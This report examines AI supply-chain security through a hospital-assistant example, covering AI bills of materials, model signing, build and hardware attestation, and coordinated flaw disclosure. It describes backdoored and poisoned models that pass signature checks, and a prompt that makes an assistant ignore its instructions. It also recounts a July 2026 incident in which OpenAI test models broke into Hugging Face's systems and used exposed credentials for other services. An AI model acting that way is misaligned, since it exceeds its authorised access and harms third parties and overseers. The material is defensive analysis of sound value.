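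The observability gap exists because AI systems rarely crash when something goes wrong. In one of Cesarano and Monperrus's examples, an assistant's answers get worse over two weeks in which its operator rebuilds the document index, tightens the filter and edits the prompt. The answers are still plausible, so the operator may notice the problem only when complaints build up, and by then it cannot tell which change caused it. The proposed remedy is to label every answer with the exact version of each component that produced it, and to watch for shifts in measures such as answer length or refusal rate.

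The hospital's vendor could do most of that alone. It could also record which adapter belongs with which base model, and which index with which embedding model, so that software can reject a wrong combination. This would solve part of the versioning problem, but the vendor would still need each outside provider to agree to keep old models available. Traceability depends even more on other organisations, because only the maker of a derived model can say for certain what went into it.

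### Who pays for the checks

A thorough evaluation of a base model used by 100 companies might cost $1 million and save each company $50,000 on average. Together they would save $5 million, but no single company would save enough to justify paying for the evaluation alone. If one paid anyway and kept the results private, another might later pay for the same work.

According to Cesarano and Monperrus, suppliers may withhold information because a licence forbids them to disclose training data, because their procedures are trade secrets, or because disclosure could increase their legal liability. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes an industry in which a handful of companies control most of the computing power and funding, so the organisations closest to the people affected may be the least able to pay for an evaluation.

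Incentives are the weakest of the five grounds because they explain why a company evaluates less than it could, not why it is unable to evaluate more. A large developer that sells to all 100 companies could pay for the evaluation and recover the cost in its prices.

### Four ways around the problem

A company that owns most of its chain can evaluate more of it, but not all of it. If the same company collects the data, trains the model, runs the servers and sells the product, its teams can share records and fix problems internally. Hopkins and colleagues make the same point about components under common control. The company has much better access than the hospital's vendor and keeps more of the benefit of its own checks. But it still trains on web pages that strangers wrote and uses open-source packages that it didn't choose, and its components can still fail when combined. Few organisations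 could afford to work this way, and if everyone else bought from those few, more products would fail together.

A second approach is to restrict what a component can do, so that safety depends less on predicting its behaviour. If the assistant cannot open patient records or send messages, even an undetectable backdoor cannot make it leak those records. This is probably the best available answer to the 2022 theorem. Restrictions help less when the permitted output can itself cause harm. The assistant has to answer questions about medicines, and it can give a wrong answer about ibuprofen without breaking any access rule. The vendor could let it quote only approved leaflet passages, which would prevent invented advice but make the assistant less useful. The software that enforces the restrictions also needs checking, though it may be short and readable.

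The vendor could also test only the final product. This avoids most of the access problem and can reveal faults that appear only when the components are combined, but it can miss rare failures. If the assistant answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a serious error, the vendor can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.1%. At 100,000 questions a month, that still allows up to 100 serious errors. The calculation also assumes that future questions resemble the test questions, which is untrue if an attacker chooses them. When the test finds a fault, it doesn't show which supplier has to fix it. The results also may not hold after the next update.

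Contracts can require suppliers to share information, announce changes in advance, allow audits and pay for damage. A supplier that has to pay for failures has a stronger reason to prevent them. But a supplier cannot truthfully guarantee something it cannot know, such as that a model it bought has no undetectable backdoor. The hospital's contract also covers only the vendor, and the volunteer who quantised the model has promised nothing to anyone. Compensation comes only after the patient has been harmed. Contracts can also reduce access, since confidentiality clauses were one of the main obstacles when Cen and her group tried to map the industry.

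### Enough evidence to act

None of these approaches allows a complete evaluation. But nobody evaluates a medicine or a bridge under every possible condition either, and people still make reasonable decisions about both. For the hospital, completeness matters less than whether one organisation can learn enough to decide what to do.

The amount of testing needed depends on the harm a wrong answer could do. If the assistant only gives visiting hours and directions, 100 wrong answers a month would be a nuisance, and a few thousand test questions would be enough. If it tells patients which medicines to stop before an operation, the same result would not be enough. The vendor would need a much larger test, a pharmacist to check those answers, or a rule that sends such questions to a nurse.

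Rejecting a product usually takes less evidence than approving it. One dangerous answer that the vendor can reproduce may justify delaying the launch, even if nobody knows which component caused it. Thousands of good answers cannot rule out a hidden trigger. A decision that can easily be reversed also needs less evidence, so the hospital might start with one ward and keep the old telephone line open.

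The vendor's own tests cannot reveal some of the most important facts, such as the exposed credentials behind the two LiteLLM attacks. Customers could have acted within minutes if someone had told them the credentials were exposed.

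## What can suppliers prove about their models, data and software?

A customer who cannot inspect a component has to rely on what its supplier discloses. This evidence ranges from written descriptions that nobody checks to records that a computer chip signs during training. Stronger evidence is harder to fake, but even the strongest shows only what a component is and how it was made, not whether it behaves safely.

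### Cards and bills of materials

Model cards and dataset cards are the weakest evidence. They can describe things that other records omit, such as known weaknesses and uses the maker advises against. But suppliers write their own cards, and *TAIBOM* (2025) points out that a card includes no check on the data or derived models it describes. An impostor can also copy a card, as happened with the fake OpenAI repository.

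A bill of materials puts some of the same information into fixed fields that software can search. An SBOM lists the software packages in a product, and an AI-BOM adds models, datasets and services. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, cover both. SPDX has separate fields for models, such as training details and limitations, and for datasets, such as origins and known biases, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a customer can quickly search the bill of materials for that component. The customer still has to trust that the supplier's list is accurate and complete.

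In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of about 50 fields for AI bills of materials (AI-BOMs). The fields cover the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance, and the bill of materials itself. In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) objected that a voluntary list cannot serve as a minimum standard, and that some fields, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. For ordinary software, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners updated their own list in July, in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (CISA, 2026).

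### An AI-BOM for the hospital's assistant

A short AI-BOM for the hospital's assistant might look like this. Under the G7 guidance, authors should write "unknown" when they lack a version number or cannot compute a hash, and the vendor here writes it for every gap.

| Component | What the vendor can fill in | What the vendor has to mark "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole assistant | Producer, version, last update, intended use | – |
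| Quantised model | Volunteer's account name, file hash, stated licence | Quantisation settings, whether the base model's licence allows this use |
| Merged model | Name | Its parents, each parent's share, their training data |
| Base model | Developer and name | Exact version, sources of the training data |
| Adapter | Training data, hash, the model version it fits | – |
| Filter | Maker, version, hash | Teacher model, training data |
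| Embedding model and document index | Names, versions, hashes, list of leaflets | The embedding model's training data |
| Software packages | Name, version and hash of each | Dependencies that no package list declares |
| Drug-interaction service | Provider, address, data sent to it | Current software version, sources of its data |

Most of the gaps concern lineage and training data. To fill them, the vendor would need answers from the volunteer, the medical firm and the base model's developer. Friedman and Leiserson argue that suppliers should record such gaps as "known unknowns" rather than drop the fields. The hospital could then see that nobody has told the vendor which models went into the merge, and decide whether to accept that.

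### How much suppliers disclose

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic generator to measure how much of an AI-BOM can be filled in from public information. Across 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, the average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100. The score measures the information available on Hugging Face, because the AI-BOMs were generated for the study and not published by suppliers.

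Even that score overstates how complete the files are, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields, such as a serial number, that every generated file contains. No model scored below 46.6. The fields based on model cards were only 19.5% complete on average. About 73% of the models had a licence entry and 39% named a dataset. Only 211 of the 97,940 models had a real description instead of placeholder text.

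Less popular models seem to have even sparser records. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million Hugging Face models and found that 29.6% declared a base model and 7.1% declared a training dataset. Models trained from scratch have no base to declare, so the share of derived models that name their base must be higher than 29.6%. In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40.0% of model publishers and 45.3% of model users named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing lineage.

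### Signing and checking one model

A hash offers little protection if the customer gets it from the same page as the file, because an attacker who controls the page can replace both. A digital signature solves this by linking the hash to an identity.

Models consist of many files, so Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers them all with one signature. The format works with several kinds of signing key, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends short-lived keys. The volunteer in the hospital example could use this method as follows.

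1. The volunteer's signing program computes a hash of every file, including the weights, settings and chat template, and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The volunteer logs in with an existing account. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, issues a certificate that confirms this identity and soon expires.
3. The program signs the list, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log.
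4. The volunteer uploads the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry along with the model.
5. The vendor's program checks the signature and the log entry, and compares the signer's identity with the one the vendor expected. It then computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

Customers can use the log entry to check the signature long after the certificate has expired. A company can also watch the log for signatures that someone else has made in its name.

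The vendor has to decide beforehand whose signatures to accept. Mir2k, the account behind two of the malicious models found in November, could have signed them under its own identity, and a vendor that accepted any valid signature would have accepted those models.

Chipmaker Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes work to add the same signing format to Kaggle, Google's model hub. No published figure from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist for the share of Hugging Face models that are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) included Hugging Face, but it predates the current signing format.

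Signatures protect only customers who check them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators still have to set up this check themselves for the models their servers download. An add-on can run it automatically before a model starts, but only for programs the operator has labelled.

### Why a backdoored model still passes

The vendor's check uses the files, the signature and the signer's identity. The model never runs during the check, so its behaviour cannot affect the result.

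Suppose again that the medical firm merged its own model with a backdoored one from an unknown account. The account's owner signs the backdoored model. The firm checks that signature, merges the models and signs the result. The volunteer then checks the firm's signature, quantises the merged model and signs the new file. All three signatures are valid, and the vendor can confirm that nobody altered the file after the volunteer signed it, even though the model in it is backdoored.

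A respected developer's signature can fail in the same way if an intruder has tampered with training. Google (2025) states that the guarantee from signing depends on trustworthy training infrastructure. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. The coalition, an industry group, advises developers to sign a model as soon as they have made it, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. Early signing does not remove flaws introduced during training.

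Signed statements can also include claims about a model's behaviour, such as a test score. The signature shows who made the claim, and customers can stop trusting a supplier whose claims turn out to be false. The risk of losing that trust probably deters Nvidia more than it deters the owner of an anonymous account, who can open another.

### Records of how someone made a component

A build attestation is a signed statement of which build system produced a file, from what inputs and by what process. In-toto is a format for these statements, and SLSA defines levels of protection for build processes. Customers can use attestations to reject packages that did not come from the official pipeline. This check could have stopped the malicious LiteLLM releases in March if, as most accounts suggest, the attackers uploaded them directly.

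Attestations are much less useful when an attacker controls the pipeline. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto move the problem from the file to whoever signs the record. They cite LiteLLM as a case where a real build system signed malicious code. That example is doubtful because the March attacker uploaded the code directly, but their argument fits the October attack, which used LiteLLM's own release pipeline.

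The original developer's signature covers a model's full-precision weights, but many people run a quantised copy made by someone else. An outsider can in principle check that copy by repeating the quantisation and comparing the files, although nobody can check a signed record of training by repeating the run.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders have enough information to do this. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and excluded two that had no weight files. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed. GGUF has no field for the compiler or other details of the build environment, and only 19 model cards gave the version of the quantisation software.

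The researchers then tried to reproduce files from four of the repositories. Using only the details on the model cards, they could not reproduce any of the files in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit version. They next supplied a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the weights. With this added information, seven of eight quantised files matched exactly on Intel-compatible processors, and five of eight on ARM processors.

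Most of the problem is therefore missing information, which publishers could easily supply. One compiler setting produced identical files on every platform tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%. For ordinary software, continuous tests show that more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, can be rebuilt to give identical files.

Repeating the quantisation would expose a volunteer who had tampered with the file, but not a backdoor in the full-precision model, because an honest quantisation of a backdoored model would still produce a matching hash. It also cannot show whether the volunteer chose harmless calibration data, the sample text that some quantisation methods use.

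### Hardware that records a training run

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The customer then has to trust the hardware but relies less on the developer's staff. Erfan and colleagues describe several research systems that use this idea. AICert links a model to its training settings and to hashes of its datasets, and Atlas combines protected hardware with a public log.

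Cesarano and Monperrus note that such attestation does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. It also covers only the training process. If the dataset contains poisoned documents, the hardware will correctly confirm that the developer trained on that dataset, but it will not detect the poisoning.

Developers also lack an efficient way to link signed records of training data to derived models, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). So even a perfect record for the base model would not automatically cover the hospital's merged and quantised copy.

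Customers who use a model through an API have no model file to check. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif proposes that providers sign each answer together with the model version that produced it. According to the draft, no working service does this yet.

### Three attacks

The table compares how these methods would work against three attacks. In the first column, an attacker registers a hub account name that its original owner has given up. In the second, someone plants text on web pages before a dataset builder copies them. The third is like LiteLLM's October attack, in which the official build system published a malicious release. "Traced later" means the record helps find affected products once someone has discovered the attack.

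| | Reused account name | Poisoned dataset | Compromised build system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Missed | Traced later if it names the dataset | Missed |
| Bill of materials | Traced later if it includes the file's hash | Traced later if it names the dataset | Traced later |
| Hash | Stopped if the customer saved the original hash | Missed | Missed by customers who accept the new version |
| Signature | Stopped if the customer requires the original signer | Missed | Missed |
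| Build attestation | Stopped if the customer requires the original build system | Traced later if it lists the data | Missed, unless it reveals an unexpected source of code |
| Hardware attestation | Stopped if the customer requires the original developer's record | Traced later | Missed if the hardware ran the malicious build |

Signatures work best against impostors, but they would fail if the attacker took over the identity used for signing, for example by buying the expired domain name behind an email address.

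None of the methods stops the poisoned dataset, because everyone in the chain truthfully records what they received. Hashes would stop a related attack, in which someone replaces pictures after the dataset builder has listed them. The Stanford researchers' warning about LAION-5B would have been easier to act on if each model's bill of materials had named its datasets.

If an attacker compromises a supplier's build system, the malicious release goes out under the supplier's real name, which makes it more convincing. In October, a bill of materials would at least have let the hospital's vendor check within minutes whether any of its products contained the malicious LiteLLM version.

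### What suppliers keep secret

Suppliers probably leave many entries blank through neglect, since a volunteer who quantises an open model has little reason to hide that model's name. Large commercial developers more often have a reason to withhold information. Friedman and Leiserson report that many of them treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so these fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. Licence terms and fear of lawsuits can also stop suppliers from disclosing information.

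The industry's own advice calls for detailed records. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) asks developers to list every data source with its version, origin, hash and processing steps. It also recommends that they record the proportions of their data mix in a form nobody can secretly alter, and sign intermediate versions of a model before each new stage of training. Contributors to the coalition's work on signing include staff of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The paper presents the data list as a basis for possible outside audits, so a developer could follow the advice while showing the list only to an auditor.

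Customers can put some pressure on suppliers. In Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), 28% of workshop participants said their organisation had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance, and 78% said theirs had only a limited or partial view of its AI supply chain. The survey behind the workshop had only 18 respondents, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

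A supplier can also answer a specific question without disclosing all its data. Friedman and Leiserson give the example of a European company that wants to avoid data collected without privacy protection. The company could ask its supplier for a signed statement, a certificate or an independent assessment. A US law will similarly require government contractors to certify that they do not use hardware components from three named Chinese companies. A supplier that lied in such a statement would risk a claim for breach of contract or a penalty for making false claims to the government.

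Protected hardware could reduce the need to trust the supplier. Laminator, another system that Erfan and colleagues describe, produces hardware-backed statements about a model's properties. In principle, a developer could use this approach to compare its training images with a list of known illegal images and publish only the signed result. Customers would learn that there were no matches without seeing the training images. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also recommends research on proof of training, which would let a developer show how it trained a model.

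These methods work only for properties that a program can check, such as whether any picture matches an entry on a list. Nobody has a program that can establish that a large language model has no backdoor.

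## How do organisations find and fix a shared flaw together?

A complete bill of materials would list the components the hospital's vendor uses, but it wouldn't show that someone has just found a flaw in one of them. The person who finds a flaw usually can't fix it, and the companies that could may not know it exists. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and together they agree when to publish it. Software companies have worked this way for about 30 years, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024).

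When a shared component has a flaw, someone has to find all the companies that use it and keep them to one timetable. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. A typical case has six steps: report, confirmation, a search for everyone affected, repair, notice to users, and publication.

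Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that makes the hospital's assistant ignore its standing instructions, and suspects that the weakness comes from the base model. Each of the six steps is harder here than for a software bug.

### Reporting and confirming the flaw

The researcher could write to the hospital, the vendor, the model hub or the base model's developer. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know what reporting options they had, even at OpenAI and Anthropic. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Anyone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to answer much the same questions for each company. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

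The developer then has to reproduce the flaw to confirm it. Many software bugs appear every time someone repeats the same steps, but the phrase may work only occasionally, so reproducing it may take many attempts. The developer also needs to know the exact model version and whether the researcher used a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave these details to an open text box.

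A developer and a researcher may also disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw. Google's vulnerability programme accepts only three of the four types of prompt attack that Google defines, and people must report harmful content in answers through a different channel.

A confirmed software flaw normally gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Some companies, such as the software maker JFrog, assign these numbers to flaws in their own products. CERT/CC can issue them for AI flaws too, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. But there is no agreed identifier for a flaw in a model's behaviour. A CVE entry normally lists the affected versions of a product, and the volunteer's merged and quantised model may not have a version number.

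### Finding everyone affected

When a package such as LiteLLM has a flaw, a coordinator can start from the public list of packages that require it. The base model's developer has no such list. It knows from its billing records which customers rent the model through its API, but it might never find the medical firm, the volunteer or the vendor if they didn't name the model theirs was built from.

The same phrase may also work on other companies' models. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute points out that someone who reports a problem in one model isn't checking every other vendor's products for it. The company that receives the report could warn its rivals, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers do so, even when those models could plausibly have the same flaw.

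### Repairing and recalling a model

Programmers can often repair software by changing a few lines of code, but a model's weights have no faulty line to correct, so the developer has to train the model further, add a filter or rewrite its standing instructions. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the repair reaches every customer at once.

The hospital's copy would take much longer to fix. The base model's developer first has to publish repaired weights. The medical firm then fine-tunes and merges them again, the volunteer quantises the result, and the vendor trains and tests a new adapter. If each of the four takes three weeks, the hospital waits 12 weeks. If the volunteer has lost interest, the vendor has to find another way to get the model quantised before the hospital can have its fix. Meanwhile, the vendor could block the phrase with its filter within a day, but a slightly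 different phrase might get through.

A car maker can recall a faulty part because it knows which cars have it and the owners can bring them in, but the developer of a downloadable model cannot recall the copies people already have. A published list of hashes of the flawed files would help users find exact copies, but not altered ones like the hospital's.

Even a developer that holds all the copies of a model can overlook one. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew a family of internal research models that had caused a security incident. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with those models. According to OpenAI's technical report, they later found another saved version and shut it down on 29 July.

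### Notice and publication

When someone publishes a software flaw, users learn that they need to update. Attackers learn where to look, but they usually still have to write a program that exploits the flaw. Publishing the researcher's phrase would give them the attack itself, since anyone could paste it into the hospital's assistant. But if nobody publishes the phrase, the vendor can't test its own product. The developer could announce the flaw first and give the phrase only to companies that use the model, if it can find them.

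Companies can't keep a flaw secret indefinitely while they repair it. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, works with a maximum of 90 days, and the hospital's 12 weeks would take nearly all of that. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), he described processes "bursting at the seams" under the number of new reports. Coopersmith (2026), in the same discussion, quoted a message in which Stanley was tempted to assume that other people could easily find any flaw that a researcher found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws in private. Coopersmith pointed to similar views among maintainers of the Linux kernel and of software that looks up internet addresses.

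The argument is strongest for bugs in public code, which anyone can search with the same tools. It is much weaker for a backdoor with a long random trigger, which a second person is unlikely to find by chance.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test reached Hugging Face's systems through a flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores and distributes software packages. The companies learned what had happened at different times.

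| Date | What happened | What the company did not yet know or say |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI reported a flaw in Artifactory to JFrog | That Artifactory had a separate flaw, which OpenAI's models would soon use |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in | Whose agent it was, or which model it used |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected its data | That its own models were responsible |
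| 19 July | A monitoring alert led OpenAI to investigate one of its tests | That the activity was connected with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies matched their evidence | Which other services the models had used |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The name of the third-party software |
| 27 July | JFrog announced repairs | – |
| 28 July | OpenAI named Artifactory in public | – |

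Before it knew who was responsible, Hugging Face advised users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. Users could do both without knowing the source. Hugging Face also said it had informed law enforcement.

The match on 20 July depended on evidence from both companies. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored in an account on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI might have suspected a connection from the credentials alone, but it needed Hugging Face's records to confirm the connection.

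OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, which might have given Hugging Face an earlier warning. It also found that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services, and promised to notify the services' owners directly (OpenAI, 2026).

Early accounts can also harm companies that did nothing wrong. The first reports described Modal, a cloud provider, as another victim. Hugging Face then clarified that the models had used a Modal customer's unprotected application, and that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

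Disclosure of the software flaws followed the usual pattern. JFrog (2026) published its statement three weeks after OpenAI's first report. According to Willison (2026), JFrog's release notes listed eight CVE entries credited to OpenAI. *Before the Hugging Face Breach* explains that JFrog's cloud customers got the fixes automatically, while companies that ran their own copies had to upgrade. By 31 July the Dutch cybersecurity agency, NCSC-NL, had issued its own notice, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026).

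Other companies had no patch they could install to correct the models' behaviour. OpenAI described the behaviour in a report and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess it and publish their findings.

### Reporting more than security bugs

The researcher's phrase is close to an ordinary security problem, but an assistant that gives wrong doses without any attack is less like one. The people who run disclosure systems have little experience with such cases. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee therefore proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure", which extends the disclosure process to model flaws in general. Developers would state in more detail what a model is for, so that others can judge when it falls short, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

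*To Err Is AI* is a case study of a trial at a hacker conference in August 2024, where 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme paid those who showed that the model's documentation needed correcting. The trial made the documentation more accurate, which helps a careful buyer, but it did not change the model's weights.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also led by Shayne Longpre, grew out of a 2024 workshop that called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and shared infrastructure for distributing reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could distribute reports by label. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports labelled "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. The paper also recommends protection from legal action,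 known as safe harbour, for researchers who test models in good faith.

FLARE-AI is a working version of many of these ideas. The reporter fills in one form with six required fields, and the website turns the answers into a report that other organisations' software can read. The reporter then chooses recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases. When the reporter names a model, the software adds its developer to the list. The website does not keep a copy of the report.

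Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several organisations promised to connect their own systems. CERT/CC's reporting platform, VINCE, is now one of the destinations for reports. CERT/CC staff and an AI security team at the same institute review the reports and can contact other affected companies.

No one has yet published measurements of whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Its designers also leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, API dependencies or shared training data. The researcher's report would therefore probably reach the base model's developer, but not the volunteer or the hospital's vendor.

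The head of FIRST, an international association of security response teams, wants AI companies to take a larger part in the existing system by becoming authorities that assign CVE numbers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami*. This would make it easier to give a flaw a number, but someone would still have to decide which kinds of model behaviour qualify.

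### The bodies that share information

Several organisations pass warnings between companies, and they differ in whom they admit and which flaws they handle.

| Body | Who takes part | What it covers | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Anyone can report, and staff contact affected companies | Vulnerabilities in software and AI | In operation, and accepts FLARE-AI reports |
| JCDC playbook | US agencies, companies and foreign partners, voluntarily | Security of AI systems | Published in January 2025 |
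| AI-ISAC | Planned for operators of critical infrastructure | Threats to AI security | Under discussion in February 2026, with no date |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers and providers of essential services | Software flaws found with AI | Launched in July 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Sharing agreement announced in March 2025 |
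| Incident databases | Anyone can submit a report | Mainly harm that has already happened | Open to the public |

The JCDC is a partnership between the US cybersecurity agency CISA and private companies. Its playbook sets out how partners can voluntarily share information about AI security (CISA, 2025). An information-sharing and analysis centre for AI (AI-ISAC) would give infrastructure operators a permanent body for this. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the government's AI Action Plan assigned the job of setting up the centre to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the National Cyber Director's office. In February 2026, a CISA official called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

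CISA now has less capacity for such work. The administration has cut the agency's staff heavily and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that public discussions of the White House's new AI security task force had left out CISA. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result.

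The administration's main new project is Gold Eagle, a Treasury-led clearinghouse meant to check reports of flaws, remove duplicates and speed up repairs. Its members include developers of open-source AI models, but the government has not named them, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Gold Eagle's task is to handle software flaws that AI systems find, so it is unclear whether it would cover a backdoor in a model's weights. Reports go through CERT/CC's VINCE platform, and Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts to handle them.

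Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members can warn one another in confidence, so it is a natural place to discuss a phrase that works on several companies' models. But a small vendor or a volunteer who quantises models cannot expect to join, and outsiders have little way to judge how much the members share.

Incident databases are far more open. Longpre and colleagues' comparison included the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, AVID and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Only the OECD monitor coordinates its reports with other organisations. A database helps developers learn from past failures, but by itself it does not alert the hospital to a flaw in a component the hospital uses today.

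None of these bodies seems to have published figures showing that it speeds up repairs. Moussouris advised Gold Eagle to measure repair times before it began work, so that people could later tell whether it had helped. From the available figures, repair seems to be the bottleneck, and faster warnings are of limited use to maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris noted that developers had repaired only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs on Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard, about 6%. The dashboard was out of date, so the true share may have been higher.

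In July 2026, CISA and US and foreign partners issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which may help companies organise the work. According to CPO Magazine's summary, it covers how software makers and online services should assess reports, repair flaws and assign CVE numbers. Moussouris objected that the guidance does not refer to the international standard on how companies should handle reports internally.

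### Outside assessors inside the laboratories

Disclosure normally starts after someone outside a company notices a problem. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors look for problems from within the companies.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to examiners who work permanently inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

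OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Coordinated disclosure normally includes a delay, which gives the company time to repair a flaw. Redactions are harder to judge from outside. If an assessor found a weakness in a commercial dataset that several developers use, the other developers would most need to know the dataset's name, but the assessed company might consider it confidential. Assessors can make their reports more useful to downstream companies by saying what kind of information the company removed.

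METR works inside both companies, so its staff are well placed to notice a weakness that the companies share. But its duty of confidentiality to each may prevent it from telling the other. The arrangements also give assessors access to developers, but not to the many companies that adapt and combine the developers' models.

### What sharing costs

Every additional person who knows about an unrepaired flaw might leak it. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of doing so, telling 10 companies creates a 10% chance of a leak, and telling 100 creates a 63% chance:

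1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10 and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A popular base model can have thousands of derived models, so warning all their makers would be almost the same as making the flaw public. One answer is to warn people in stages, starting with those who can repair the flaw or protect the most users. Dan Lorenc, head of the security company Chainguard, expects the growing number of coordinators to need "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

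Collecting reports in one place also means that an intruder could steal details of many unrepaired flaws at once. Moussouris raised this concern about Gold Eagle's use of VINCE. FLARE-AI reduces the risk by not storing reports, but each recipient still has to protect its own copy.

Once a flaw is published, users may have only days to act. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) covers another flaw in Artifactory, dated 28 August. By 2 September CISA had listed the flaw as one that attackers were exploiting. The security company Mandiant said in March that fixes arrived on average seven days after attackers had a working way to exploit a flaw.

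Small organisations fare worst on such timetables. They often have nobody to read warnings at weekends, and they seldom belong to the groups that are warned first. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that machine-readable reports may favour large companies, which can afford to connect such reports to their own systems. A small company may also receive advice that doesn't fit its circumstances. Moussouris argues that a central body cannot set one order of repairs that suits a hospital, a bank and a government agency.

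Large developers have their own reasons not to share what they find. A company that tells rivals about a flaw reveals a weakness in its product and may save them the work of finding it. All the companies would gain if everyone shared, but each does better by learning from the others and sharing little itself. This probably explains part of the silence that Longpre and colleagues found. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can reduce the problem by passing on a warning without naming the company that found the flaw.

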